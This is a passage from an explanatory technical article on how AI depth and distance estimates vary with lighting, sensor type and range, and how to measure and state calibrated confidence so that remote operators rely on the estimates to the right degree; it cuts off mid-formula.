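# Reporting confidence with AI distance estimates so that operators rely on them to the right degree

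## What a distance report has to tell the operator

A drone can show its pilot the gap to a wall, and a remotely driven robot can show its driver how far away the next obstacle is. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems estimate these distances in several ways. Software can calculate depth from the shift between the views through a stereo camera's two lenses, and a trained network can infer depth from a single image. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, gives the distance in a sentence. All of these methods work better in some conditions than in others, and accuracy tends to fall in poor light. The operator, the person who receives the distance and decides what to do with it, cannot tell from the number alone how accurate it is. Designers therefore attach a statement of confidence to the distance, which helps only if the statement is true and the operator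 acts on it.

In an example with invented figures, an operator drives an inspection robot through a service tunnel by remote control. The robot's stereo camera reports an obstacle at 4.0 m, and the operator needs at least 3.8 m to turn. The true distances for that reading follow a bell curve centred on 4.0 m, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical error) of 0.1 m in good light and 0.4 m in near darkness. The spare 0.2 m is therefore two standard deviations in good light but only half of one in near darkness. For the same reading, the robot has room to turn in about 98 cases out of 100 in good light and about 69 out of 100 in near darkness.

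The screen shows "4.0 m" in both the light and the dark. An operator who turns whenever it appears will hit something in nearly a third of the dark cases. An operator who learns from those collisions never to turn on that reading gives up 98 safe turns in the light to avoid two collisions there.

### Trust and reliance

The terms for these two mistakes come from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. Later work applies both terms to single pieces of advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a study of people managing uncrewed vehicles, defines misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice.

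Relying on automation too much or too little does damage. Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. At some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Distance reports are hard to fit into this scheme because almost no report is exactly right, so what counts as wrong has to depend on the task. For the robot, a reading of 4.0 m counts as wrong if the true gap is under 3.8 m, but a reading that is off by 0.15 m may be good enough. One collision doesn't prove over-reliance either. An operator who turns whenever there is a 98% chance of success will still hit something occasionally, so an evaluator can judge reliance only over many reports.

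Trust differs from reliance, which is behaviour. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Whether trust leads to reliance also depends on workload, available time and the operator's confidence in his or her own skill. An operator may trust an automatic aid but leave it off because switching it on is too much trouble. The robot's operator may doubt the camera and turn anyway because the shift is nearly over. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what operators did.

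*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) shows one way to measure misuse and disuse. Participants viewed about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and, with an automated aid's verdict available, decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The researchers measured misuse as the probability of an error when the aid was wrong (0.27) and disuse as the probability of an error when the aid was right (0.13). The measure is rough because a participant who ignored the aid and made the same mistake unassisted would also add to the misuse figure. In companion experiments, people saw the aid's verdicts only after giving their own. Of those who had learned from feedback that the aid was far better than they were, 81% still chose to stake their reward on their own answers. Similar aids led to over-reliance under one procedure and under-reliance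 under another, so a designer cannot assume that operators naturally tend towards either.

What the designer wants is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the actual reliability of the system. *The More You Know* (2019), a study of trust in automated driving, traces the idea to work by Muir in 1987. Lee and See add two refinements that matter a good deal for distance reports:

- Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large drop in the system's accuracy produces only a small drop in trust.
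- Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes from moment to moment, including changes in the surroundings that affect what the system can do.

The robot may pass from a lit hall into a dark duct within a minute. An operator whose trust matches the camera's average performance over the shift is loosely calibrated but still trusts the camera too little in the hall and too much in the duct.

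Experience might teach an operator to adjust, but slowly and only through collisions. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) argue in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* that people could set their trust case by case, without long experience of a system, if it gave reasons for its outputs and stated its uncertainty. They support the proposal with a hypothetical military example and a review of other research, so it remains a hypothesis about operators.

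Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibrated trust presupposes a correct answer against which to judge the system, and that many real decisions have none. They accept the idea for well-defined problems, and the distance to an obstacle is one, since it can be checked with a tape measure. But their objection does apply to the wider decision about what the operator should do. In their example, a hiker follows a correct recommendation of the shorter path, finds no shelter there from a storm, slips and is hurt. Likewise, the robot's operator could rely on the distance to the right degree and still decide badly by turning when it would have been wiser to wait for a lamp.

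### A percentage needs a claim

Printing a percentage beside the distance, as in "4.0 m, 85% confident", is not enough, because it leaves out what the 85% is a probability of.

A probability applies to a claim that can be true or false, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". Distance is continuous, so the chance that the true gap is exactly 4.0 m is zero. The 85% must therefore be the probability that the distance falls within a range around 4.0 m or exceeds some limit, but the phrase gives neither. The operator has to fill in the missing range or limit, and at least three interpretations are reasonable.

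The operator may take the phrase to mean an 85% chance that the true distance is between 3.9 and 4.1 m. The turn needs 3.8 m, which is well below that range. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true distance is less than 3.8 m is about 1 in 500, so turning is sensible.

Another operator takes the figure to mean an 85% chance that there is enough room to turn. On that reading, about one turn in seven would end in a collision, so it makes sense to stop and measure again unless a collision would be harmless.

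An operator used to instrument specifications may read "85%" as accuracy and conclude that the distance could be off by up to 15%, or 0.6 m. The gap might be only 3.4 m, so this operator backs up 0.4 m before turning, which leaves 3.8 m even in the worst case.

The same words on the same screen have led to three different actions. The designer has an equally serious problem, because the percentage for the same estimate varies widely depending on the claim. The figures below use the illustrative errors given earlier.

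| Claim about a reading of 4.0 m | Good light | Near darkness |
|---|---|---|
| True distance is within 0.1 m of 4.0 m | 68% | 20% |
| True distance is at least 3.8 m | 98% | 69% |
| True distance is within 0.6 m of 4.0 m | over 99% | 87% |

One designer could truthfully print "87% confident" on the dark reading by using the loosest claim, while another printed "68% confident" on the far better reading in good light by using the strictest. An operator who used both systems would trust the worse reading more.

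People often misread the percentages in weather forecasts. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York about what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that rain falls on 3 out of 10 days with conditions like today's. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that reading, but only a third to a fifth of respondents in the European cities did. The most common answer there was that it will rain 30% of the time. Others thought it would rain in 30% of the region, and a few volunteered that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expect rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the confusion to forecasts that don't state the reference class, the set of cases the percentage refers to. Familiarity helped only a little. The correlation between the share of a person's life spent with such forecasts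 and choosing the correct reading was 0.2. Operators will probably not learn what an unexplained percentage means just by seeing it every day.

The survey also suggests that misunderstanding may have little effect on what people do. Asked how likely rain had to be before they took an umbrella, people gave average thresholds of 55.9%, 53.5% and 50.6%, depending on which of the three readings they had chosen, so they would have behaved much alike despite disagreeing about the meaning. Misunderstanding would probably matter more with distances, though this inference rests on arithmetic and the survey did not test it. A person deciding about an umbrella compares the same percentage with a personal threshold under every reading. The robot's operator compares a distance with 3.8 m, and that distance changes with each reading of "85% confident".

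### Ranges, coverage and calibrated confidence

The single figure of 4.0 m is a point estimate. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true distance with a stated probability. For the robot, again with illustrative figures, the 80% prediction interval around a reading of 4.0 m runs from about 3.9 to 4.1 m in good light and from about 3.5 to 4.5 m in near darkness. The point estimate is the same in both conditions, but the interval is about five times as wide in the dark.

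Coverage is the share of cases in which the true distance falls inside the stated interval. Suppose an evaluator has the robot approach 100 obstacles in near darkness, records the 80% interval each time and measures the true distance with a laser. If 80 of the true distances lie inside their intervals, coverage is 80%, which matches the stated confidence. If only 62 do, the system is overconfident and its intervals are too narrow. If 97 do, the intervals are wider than they need to be, and operators will reject manoeuvres that had plenty of room.

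Confidence is calibrated when the stated probability matches how often the statement turns out to be true. This applies to a limit as well as to a range. If the screen shows "at least 3.8 m: 70%" on many occasions, the true distance should be at least 3.8 m on about 70% of them.

A stated probability can match the observed frequency only over a particular set of cases, called the reference class. Suppose half of the robot's 4.0 m readings come from good light and half from near darkness, and the robot has room to turn in about 83% of all these cases. A designer could print "at least 3.8 m: 83%" on every reading and pass a calibration test, but the operator would learn nothing about how reliable the current reading is. The statement becomes useful when the designer measures the error separately for each range of lighting conditions and prints 98% in good light and 69% in near darkness.

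### From error to confidence, and from confidence to reliance

A confidence statement helps operators rely on a distance estimate to the right degree only if two conditions are met, and either can fail without the other. The stated confidence must match the system's error, which is a matter of measurement and statistics. The operator's reliance must match the stated confidence, which depends on wording, display, training and the pressures of the job.

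Suppose the screen shows "at least 3.8 m: 95%" in near darkness, where the true probability is 69%. An operator whose rule is to turn at 90% or more will hit something in 31 turns out of 100. More training would not help, because the operator read the screen correctly and followed the rule. Language models are prone to this kind of overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models on a range of tasks, found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average.

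Even if the screen shows an accurate 69%, an operator who ignores the percentage will see that 4.0 is more than 3.8 and turn. Collisions will be as frequent as before, and better statistics would not prevent them. Under-reliance can arise in the same way, when an operator who had bad experiences in the duct rejects an accurate 98% in the hall.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) documents a gap of this sort between a model and its users. The study measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, for the model's own confidence and for that of people who had read its standard explanations. The model's calibration error was much lower. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the accuracy of the answers. The study measured beliefs about accuracy, which are closer to trust than to reliance,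 but it shows that a system's internal confidence can be fairly well calibrated and still not reach the user.

The two faults can also offset each other, and then repairing only one makes matters worse. Suppose an overconfident system shows 95% in the dark and 99.9% in good light, and its operators have learned from experience to turn only at 99% or above. They turn in the well-lit hall but not in the dark duct, and have few collisions, so an evaluator who counts collisions finds nothing wrong. If an engineer then corrects the display to the true 69% and 98%, operators who keep to their old rule will not turn in either place.

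## Measuring how light changes the error

The robot's errors of 0.1 m in good light and 0.4 m in near darkness are invented. For a real system, an evaluator has to measure them. The evaluator first has to know how the sensor obtains distance, because dimmer light doesn't always call for lower confidence. It usually does for ordinary cameras, but some depth sensors work in total darkness and fail in sunshine.

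### What light does to each kind of sensor

A passive stereo camera relies on the light already in the scene. Its software estimates distance by finding the same point in both images and measuring how far it shifts between them, which is farther for nearer objects. Finding that point requires visible detail. *Commodity RGB-D Sensors* (2019), an overview of consumer depth cameras, notes that a dark room can spoil the matching much as a uniformly coloured surface does.

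Images taken in the dark are noisy partly because the number of photons reaching each pixel varies randomly. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. *DepthDark* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the electronics add more noise when they read out the pixels and round the values. The camera amplifies all this noise when it turns up its gain to compensate for the dark.

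Active stereo adds a projector that covers the scene with infrared dots, so the software has something to match even on a blank wall at night. Keselman, Woodfill and colleagues (2017) report in *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* that Intel's R200 works both at 0 lux (no visible light) and in broad daylight, where its two cameras can use the infrared in sunlight. But those cameras block visible light, and LEDs emit hardly any infrared. With the projector off, the cameras would detect almost nothing in an LED-lit office, even if the room looked bright to the operator.

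Structured light also relies on a projected pattern, but it uses one camera and compares the image with a stored copy of the pattern. Microsoft's first Kinect, a games accessory from 2010, works this way. Its dots are infrared, and sunlight, which also contains infrared, can make them undetectable. *Depth Estimation by Combining Binocular Stereo and Monocular Structured-Light* (2022) shows more holes in the Kinect's depth maps outdoors than indoors. The combined system in that study relied on passive stereo in the sun and still gave dense depth maps, though the study compared the outdoor results only by eye because true distances were hard to obtain.

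Time-of-flight sensors measure how long their own light takes to travel to an object and back. The continuous-wave type, which includes the second Kinect, emits light that brightens and dims in a regular cycle and calculates the travel time from how far the returning cycle lags behind the emitted one. Strong background light can saturate the pixels, and *Kinect Range Sensing* (Sarbolandi, Lefloch and Kolb, 2015) describes the optical filters and on-chip circuits that manufacturers use to counter this.

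Sources differ on how well those remedies work. *Gated Stereo* (2023) says that sensitivity to ambient light has confined continuous-wave sensors to indoor use. *Design and Construction of Unmanned Ground Vehicles for Sub-Canopy Plant Phenotyping* (2019), which concerns farm robots, agrees that direct sunlight makes time-of-flight cameras noisy but considers them generally suitable for outdoor farm work. Lidar that times the return of short laser pulses is less vulnerable. *An Overview of Depth Cameras and Range Scanners Based on Time-of-Flight Technologies* (2020) states that pulsed devices can operate in adverse outdoor light and continuous-wave devices cannot.

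A network that infers depth from a single image, with no second view or light source of its own, relies on cues it learned in training, such as the apparent size of a car or the place where an object meets the ground. Darkness hides many of those cues, and street lamps and headlights add flare that daytime training images lack. Vision-language models, covered in a later section, depend on the same kind of image.

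Lowering confidence whenever the scene gets darker is roughly right for a passive camera. With structured light or continuous-wave time-of-flight, the same rule could assign the highest confidence to distance estimates made in the sensor's worst conditions, as when a robot drives out of a tunnel into the sun.

### How range multiplies the stereo error

For stereo, geometry shows how a matching error turns into a distance error. Let f be the focal length in pixels, B the baseline (the distance between the two lenses) and d the shift in pixels between the two images, known as the disparity. The distance Z is then

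Z = fB / d.

Differentiating with respect to d gives a change in distance of fB/d² for each pixel of change in disparity. Since d = fB/Z, that is the same as Z²/(fB), and so

standard deviation of distance = Z²/(fB) × standard deviation of the matching error in pixels.

For example, if a camera has f = 700 pixels and B = 0.12 m, then fB is 84. At 4 m, the disparity is 21 pixels, and a one-pixel error in disparity changes the distance estimate by 16/84, or about 0.19 m. At 10 m, the disparity is 8.4 pixels, and the same error changes the estimate by 100/84, or about 1.19 m.

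| Matching error | Distance error at 4 m | Distance error at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 pixel | 0.05 m | 0.30 m |
| 1 pixel | 0.19 m | 1.19 m |

If poor light raises the matching error from 0.25 pixel to 1 pixel, the distance error quadruples at both 4 m and 10 m. Moving from 4 m to 10 m multiplies it by another 6.25, so the error for an obstacle at 10 m in poor light is 25 times the error for one at 4 m in good light. The inspection robot's invented errors of 0.1 m and 0.4 m at 4 m would correspond to matching errors of about half a pixel and two pixels on this camera. At 10 m, those distance errors would grow to about 0.6 m and 2.5 m.

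Measurements support the square law. Keselman and colleagues pointed an R200 at a flat wall and found a scatter of 2.1 mm at 1 m and 8.0 mm at 2 m, close to the fourfold increase the formula predicts. They put the matching error at roughly 0.1 pixel for passive systems and measured 0.05 to 0.08 pixel on the R200, so an error of a whole pixel is poor. They also warn that an active camera's matching error rises at long range because the projected light weakens with the square of distance, so the total error there grows faster than Z².

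The formula also assumes small errors, and large ones are uneven. At 10 m, a disparity one pixel too small gives a reading of 11.35 m and one a pixel too large gives 8.94 m, so the worse error is the one that overstates the distance. The formula doesn't predict mismatches either, such as when the software matches one pipe bracket to its identical neighbour. On the illustrative camera, a match that is 7 pixels off can turn 4 m into 6 m.

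The amount of matching error that image noise causes depends on the software. Keselman and colleagues added realistic noise to one scene from a standard stereo test set and ran two matching algorithms on it. With ELAS, a published reference method, the average error rose from 3.5 to 11.5 pixels, and the share of the image with any depth reading fell from 78% to 63%. With the R200's algorithm, the error rose only from 4.9 to 5.6 pixels, and the share fell from 68% to 60%. Noise can therefore reduce both the accuracy and the number of distance readings, so an evaluator needs to record both.

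### Day, rain and night errors of learned depth

No comparable formula exists for depth learned from single images, so the evidence has to come from tests, most of which use driving data. *RoSAMDepth* (Gao, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nuScenes, a collection of road recordings with lidar distances, and RobotCar, a similar collection from Oxford. The nuScenes test used 4,449 clear-day, 1,088 rainy and 602 night frames, and scored points up to 80 m away. (The paper gives the total as 6,019, but these counts add up to 6,139.) The RobotCar test used 702 day and 709 night images, and scored points up to 50 m away.

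The papers in this field share three main measures:

- Absolute relative error (AbsRel) is the average size of the error as a fraction of the true distance. An AbsRel of 0.12 would mean an average error of about half a metre at 4 m.
- Root mean square error (RMSE) is in metres. It squares the errors before averaging, so large ones count most.
- Threshold accuracy (δ1) is the share of points where the estimate and the true distance differ by a factor of less than 1.25. A reading of 4.9 m for a true 4.0 m would pass.

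The table gives Gao and colleagues' results for their own model and for Monodepth2, an older model often used as a baseline. Both models work from single frames.

| Test set | Monodepth2: AbsRel | RMSE | δ1 | RoSAMDepth: AbsRel | RMSE | δ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, clear day | 0.133 | 6.46 m | 86% | 0.117 | 6.12 m | 86% |
| nuScenes, rain | 0.157 | 7.45 m | 79% | 0.130 | 6.80 m | 82% |
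| nuScenes, night | 0.242 | 10.92 m | 58% | 0.174 | 7.97 m | 73% |
| RobotCar, day | 0.121 | 3.34 m | 87% | 0.101 | 3.02 m | 89% |
| RobotCar, night | 0.391 | 8.23 m | 23% | 0.107 | 3.29 m | 87% |

Error is higher at night than by day in every comparison here, but the size of the increase varies widely. RoSAMDepth's relative error is 49% higher at night on nuScenes and only 6% higher on RobotCar. Monodepth2's error rises by 81% on nuScenes and more than triples on RobotCar. Designers therefore can't take a standard night penalty from a paper. The cameras may explain part of the difference, since Zeng and colleagues attribute the generally better night results on RobotCar to image processing that leaves its pictures cleaner.

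RNW, a model designed for night scenes, has a lower relative error at night (0.185) than by day (0.297) on RobotCar. *Always Clear Depth* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists the same figures and marks them as rescaled, which means that the testers multiplied each prediction by whatever factor made its median match the lidar's. Rescaled scores therefore don't show whether a model tends to report everything too near or too far. The inspection robot has no lidar to correct its estimates, so its evaluator should ignore rescaled scores and test metric depth, the distance in real units that the operator receives.

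Adding night images to the training data does not always reduce the error at night. Jiang and colleagues found that Monodepth2 had a relative error of 0.28 on nuScenes nights after training on clear days alone, and 2.33 after training on day, night and rain together, which means the estimates were off by more than twice the true distance on average. Monodepth2 learns from video without known distances, on the assumption that a surface looks the same from one frame to the next. Jiang and colleagues explain that darkness and moving reflections break this assumption.

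Large general-purpose models also perform poorly at night. Zeng and colleagues tested Depth Anything V2, which was trained on about 62 million real images, and measured a relative error of 0.272 on nuScenes nights and 0.235 on RobotCar nights. Adapting the model with artificially darkened images cut the errors to 0.210 and 0.157. They excluded points beyond 60 m for nuScenes and 40 m for RobotCar, so their figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

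Brightening a dark picture before estimating depth may not reduce the error. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EAG3R* on three night drives from MVSEC, another driving collection with lidar distances. They ran a widely used enhancement network on the images and passed the results to two existing depth models. DUSt3R got worse on all three drives, with relative error rising from 0.407 to 0.425, from 0.415 to 0.462 and from 0.463 to 0.525. MonST3R stayed at 0.370 on the first drive and got slightly worse on the other two. Brightening amplifies noise along with the signal, and it may produce pictures unlike those the depth model was trained on. It did help slightly when Wu and colleagues trained the enhancement and the depth model together, in a system that also used a sensor for rapid brightness changes, with relative error on the third drive falling from 0.297 to 0.291. A picture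 that looks clearer to the operator is therefore not evidence that the distance estimate is more accurate.

All of these results concern roads, and most of the models had trained on similar driving footage. The results show that light can change the error a great deal, but the size of the effect for an obstacle 4 m away in a service tunnel has to be measured in the tunnel.

### Choosing the lighting bands

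A lighting band is a range of lighting conditions for which the evaluator measures distance error separately. Brightness alone isn't enough to define a band. A lamp shining into the lens can ruin a reading in an otherwise well-lit hall, and an obstacle in front of a bright opening may appear almost black because the camera sets its exposure for the background. The table below gives an example set of bands for the inspection robot, with invented figures.

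| Band | Light on the obstacle | Glare or backlight | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit hall | 100 lux or more | None | Under 5 ms |
| Dim passage | 5 to 100 lux | None | 5 to 30 ms |
| Dark duct | Under 5 lux | None | 30 ms, the camera's limit |
| Glare | Any | Lamp or its reflection in view | Varies |
| Backlight | Any | Bright opening behind the obstacle | Short |

Exposure time belongs in the definition because it affects the error directly. A long exposure gathers more light but blurs the picture if the robot is moving, while a short one leaves more noise. Keselman and colleagues found that when light is the limiting factor, the R200's usable range is roughly proportional to the square root of the time available for each frame. By that rule, a range of 6 m at 30 frames per second would shrink to about 3.5 m at 90. The robot's software can also read exposure time during a shift,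 when light meter readings at the obstacle aren't available.

Lux measures only visible light, so it is the wrong unit for a sensor that uses infrared. In a controlled test, Sarbolandi and colleagues instead used a power meter calibrated to the Kinect's wavelength of 850 nm. They placed each Kinect 1.2 m from a white wall, lit the wall with up to three 400-watt halogen lamps, and measured the light coming off it. To relate the lamps to daylight, they also measured direct sun on a clear summer day at 11 milliwatts per square centimetre. An evaluator can use the same setup for almost any depth camera.

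Darkening daytime pictures on a computer is a cheaper way to fill the dark bands, but it understates the error. *Synthetic-to-Real Self-supervised Robust Depth Estimation via Learning with Motion and Structure Priors* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's relative error was 70% higher when it was moved from synthetic to real night images.

The evaluator then takes readings in each light band at each range. Five bands at 2, 4, 6 and 10 m make 20 combinations. Stereo requires fewer readings because the matching error in pixels stays roughly constant with distance. The evaluator can convert every error to pixels, estimate one figure for each band and use the formula to calculate the distance error at any range, confirming the results with a few spot checks. For active sensors, whose light fades with distance, the spot checks should include the longest range in use.

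Surfaces also affect the readings. Keselman and colleagues' formula for the R200 implies that the usable range falls from 6 m to under 2 m for a floor that reflects a fifth of the light, slopes away at 60 degrees and lies off the centre of the view. *Depth Ranging Performance Evaluation and Improvement for RGB-D Cameras* (2020), another study for farm robots, lists differences in how parts of a plant reflect light among the factors that affect outdoor readings. With the second Kinect about 1 m from a wall, Sarbolandi and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 4 mm at the centre pixel and 24 mm at a corner, which receives less of the sensor's own light. The test obstacles should therefore be the pipes, cables and wet concrete that the robot will meet, and some should appear near the edge of the picture.

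### Collecting reference distances

For each reading, the evaluator needs the true distance, usually from a laser rangefinder. The laser must measure from the same origin as the camera, to the same point on the obstacle. A laser mounted 5 cm behind the lens makes every camera reading look 5 cm too short. Random error in the laser also inflates the measured spread of the camera's errors. The two spreads add as squares, so a small laser error has little effect. If the camera's true spread is 5 cm, a laser with a spread of 1 cm inflates the measured spread by about 2%, but one with a spread of 4 cm inflates it by 28%.

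Some depth cameras drift as they warm up, so an evaluator who tests the lit hall with a cold camera and the dark duct an hour later could mistake that drift for an effect of light. Letting the camera warm up first and mixing the order of the bands avoids this. The robot should also move as it does at work, because motion affects sensors in different ways. Motion blurs an ordinary camera's image in the dark, but it averages out the speckle of the R200's laser projector. The R200's error was nearly 40% lower with a spinning target than with a still one.

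For each combination of band and range, the evaluator subtracts the true distance from each reported distance, then calculates the bias and spread of the differences. Bias is the average of the differences with their signs kept, and it shows whether the system tends to report too near or too far. Spread is their standard deviation.

RMSE combines bias and spread. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one camera reports distances 0.3 m too long on average with a spread of 0.1 m, and another has no bias and a spread of 0.32 m. Both have an RMSE of about 0.32 m. When the first camera reports 4.0 m, the true gap is typically 3.7 m, and the robot has room to turn about one time in six. When the second reports 4.0 m, the robot has room about three times in four. If the first camera's bias is steady, the designer can subtract 0.3 m from its readings and make it much more accurate than the second,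 but no correction removes the second camera's spread.

Some common tests miss bias. Keselman and colleagues estimated noise by fitting a flat plane to the readings from a wall and measuring the scatter around it. This method would not detect that a camera had placed the whole wall 0.2 m too far away. The researchers checked for offsets separately and found that imperfect calibration typically caused an error of about 5 mm at 1 m, more than twice the 2.1 mm of scatter at that distance.

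Light may change the bias as well as the spread. Yan and colleagues compared a model's predicted distances for real day, night and rain images. Predictions under 30 m were more common at night than by day, and predictions of long distances were more common in rain. They attributed this to poor visibility at long range and blur from the rain. The images showed different scenes and the comparison did not use true distances, so the evidence for bias is only suggestive. The direction of any bias would matter to the robot's operator, because a distance reported too short wastes a turn, while one reported too long can cause a collision.

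Missing readings need a separate column, because an average error calculated only from the readings a camera returns can make a dark band look better than it is. The R200 lets its user choose how strictly it discards doubtful matches. For a scene too close to measure, where any reading is false, the loosest setting returned depth for 91.3% of the image and the strictest for 0.5%. Stricter filtering also reduced the distance at which the camera still returned 95% of its readings from a white wall, from 7.0 m to 4.2 m.

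### How many readings are enough

Later steps turn the measured errors into intervals with a stated coverage, and the number of readings limits how well anyone can check that coverage. If the true coverage is p and the evaluator takes n independent readings, the standard error of the observed coverage is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% coverage, 100 readings give a standard error of 3 percentage points, and halving that to 1.5 takes 400 readings. Observed coverage usually falls within two standard errors of the true coverage, so a system whose intervals cover 90% could score from 84% to 96% on 100 readings. Taking 400 readings for each of the 20 combinations of band and range would require 8,000 in total, so it makes sense to collect most of them where the operator's decision could go either way, such as around 4 m for the robot.

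These figures hold only for independent readings, and successive video frames are not independent. Keselman and colleagues averaged more than 1,000 frames of a still scene, and the surface still came out bumpy because each frame repeated the same matching errors. Suppose an evaluator parks the robot in 20 places and records 20 frames in each. If the error depends mainly on the place, the 400 frames give little more information than 20 independent readings, and the standard error is nearly 7 points instead of 1.5. Each reading should come from a fresh approach, with a different position, obstacle or surface.

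Rare, gross errors are even harder to measure. If one dark reading in 100 is a mismatch that turns 4 m into 6 m, an evaluator who takes 100 independent readings has a 37% chance of seeing none.

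## Turning measured error into a confidence that holds

An evaluator who has measured the robot's errors knows their spread in each lighting band. Many depth systems also output an uncertainty value with every reading, which may help separate good readings from bad ones taken in the same light. But this value is often too large or too small, so the designer has to correct it against measured errors before an operator sees it.

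### Where an uncertainty value comes from

The built-in confidence of a sensor or depth model is the confidence value it outputs with each measurement. In a sensor, this value usually reflects signal quality, such as how well the two stereo images matched or how much light came back.

A depth network can learn to predict its own error. For each pixel it outputs a distance μ and a variance s², where s is the expected spread of the error. Training adjusts both to minimise

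½ [(y − μ)² / s² + log s²],

where y is the true distance. The first term is large when a big error comes with a small s. The second grows with s, so a network that always output a huge spread would also score badly. For an error of 0.4 m, the expression equals 5.7 if s is 0.1 m, −0.4 if s is 0.4 m and 0.5 if s is 1.6 m. Training therefore pushes s towards the typical error on the training images. Errors on new images are usually larger, and nothing in the formula allows for that.

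An ensemble is a set of networks that differ in their random starting points or training. Each estimates the same distance, and the spread of the estimates is used as the uncertainty. If five networks give 3.6, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.4 m, the mean is 4.0 m and the standard deviation is 0.29 m. Running one network several times takes less computing. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a different random part of the network on each pass, and test-time augmentation flips the picture. All these methods miss errors that the estimates share. If every network gives 4.0 m for a true gap of 3.5 m, the spread is zero even though the estimate is off by 0.5 m.

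*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich, 2025) compared five uncertainty methods on Depth Anything V2. Besides learned variance, dropout and flipping, the researchers tested a sub-ensemble, which gives one shared network ten separate output stages, and a learned confidence that weights each pixel's error during training. The four datasets covered indoor rooms (NYUv2), city streets (Cityscapes), aerial photographs (UseGeo) and household objects (HOPE). For HOPE, they trained the model on synthetic images and tested it on real ones.

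The table shows the share of inaccurate pixels that each method marked as uncertain, using the largest version of the model. A pixel counts as uncertain if its uncertainty is above the median for that picture, and as inaccurate if it fails the δ1 test, which requires the estimate to be within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Since half of all pixels are marked uncertain, random marking would catch about 50% of the inaccurate ones.

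| Method | Indoor | Streets | Aerial | Objects | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned variance | 91% | 62% | 29% | 61% | 57 ms |
| Learned confidence | 27% | 49% | 48% | 43% | 57 ms |
| Dropout, ten passes | 80% | 58% | 67% | 58% | 570 ms |
| Sub-ensemble | 73% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 132 ms |
| Flipped pictures | 60% | 43% | 60% | 58% | 173 ms |

Learned variance did best on three datasets and took no longer than the unmodified model, but on the aerial images it did much worse than chance. Landgraf and colleagues suggest that the large distances there inflated the training penalty, which they had not adjusted for each dataset. Dropout never fell below 58%, but it took ten times as long, which could matter on a moving robot.

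These scores measure how well an uncertainty value sorts pixels within an image. They would be the same if every value were ten times too small, because the median would shrink by the same factor. The comparison is a reason to try learned variance, but it doesn't justify showing the result in metres.

### What depth sensors document about their confidence

Manufacturers document confidence values mainly as a way to discard bad pixels. On devices with a lidar scanner, Apple's *confidenceMap* rates the confidence of each depth pixel as low, medium or high. Apple notes that natural light can reduce confidence for surfaces that are highly reflective or absorb a lot of light. The three levels, defined in *ARConfidenceLevel*, have no probability or error size attached.

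Google's *Use Raw Depth in your Android NDK app* describes a confidence scale from 0 to 255. Textured areas such as trees generally get higher values than plain ones, and surfaces with no texture usually get zero. Android's *ImageFormat* comes closest to a probability. One of its depth formats has eight confidence values from 0% to 100%, each "an estimate of correctness", but the definition doesn't say how close a measurement must be to count as correct. The second-highest value, 6/7 or about 86%, is therefore as ambiguous as "85% confident" on the robot's screen.

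Confidence scales don't all run in the same direction. In Stereolabs' *depth settings* for its ZED cameras, 0 is high confidence and 100 is low. Luxonis' *Configuring Stereo Depth* also puts maximum confidence at 0, with the minimum at 255. But in Luxonis' neural depth mode, values above the threshold count as valid, according to *Struct NeuralDepthConfig::PostProcessing* in the documentation for ROS, a robotics software project. A developer who switched modes without noticing the reversal could keep the bad pixels and discard the good ones.

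Some of these confidence values do change with light. ROS's *Struct StereoDepthConfig::PostProcessing* includes a filter that assigns low confidence to pixels that are too dark or too bright. For one time-of-flight camera, the value behind Basler's *confidence threshold* rises with the amount of light a pixel collects. It measures signal strength, which can be high even when the distance is wrong, for example when light bounces off a wet floor on its way back to the camera. LUCID's *Pixel Formats* (2025) describes a value calculated from variations in the light signal over time, with higher values for more reliable depth.

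None of these descriptions links a confidence value to the chance that the true distance lies within a stated range. To establish that link, an evaluator has to group readings with similar confidence values and use reference distances to count how many in each group were close enough for the task.

### An audit of seven reconstruction models

*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checked whether built-in confidence can serve as a measure of error in seven models that reconstruct a scene in 3D from ordinary images. Two of them, DUSt3R and MonST3R, were also in the image-brightening test. The audit covered 13 datasets and nearly 28 billion pixels. Most of the models have two outputs, each with its own confidence, which made 168 combinations of model, dataset and output.

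These models learn a confidence C for each pixel by minimising

C × e − α log C,

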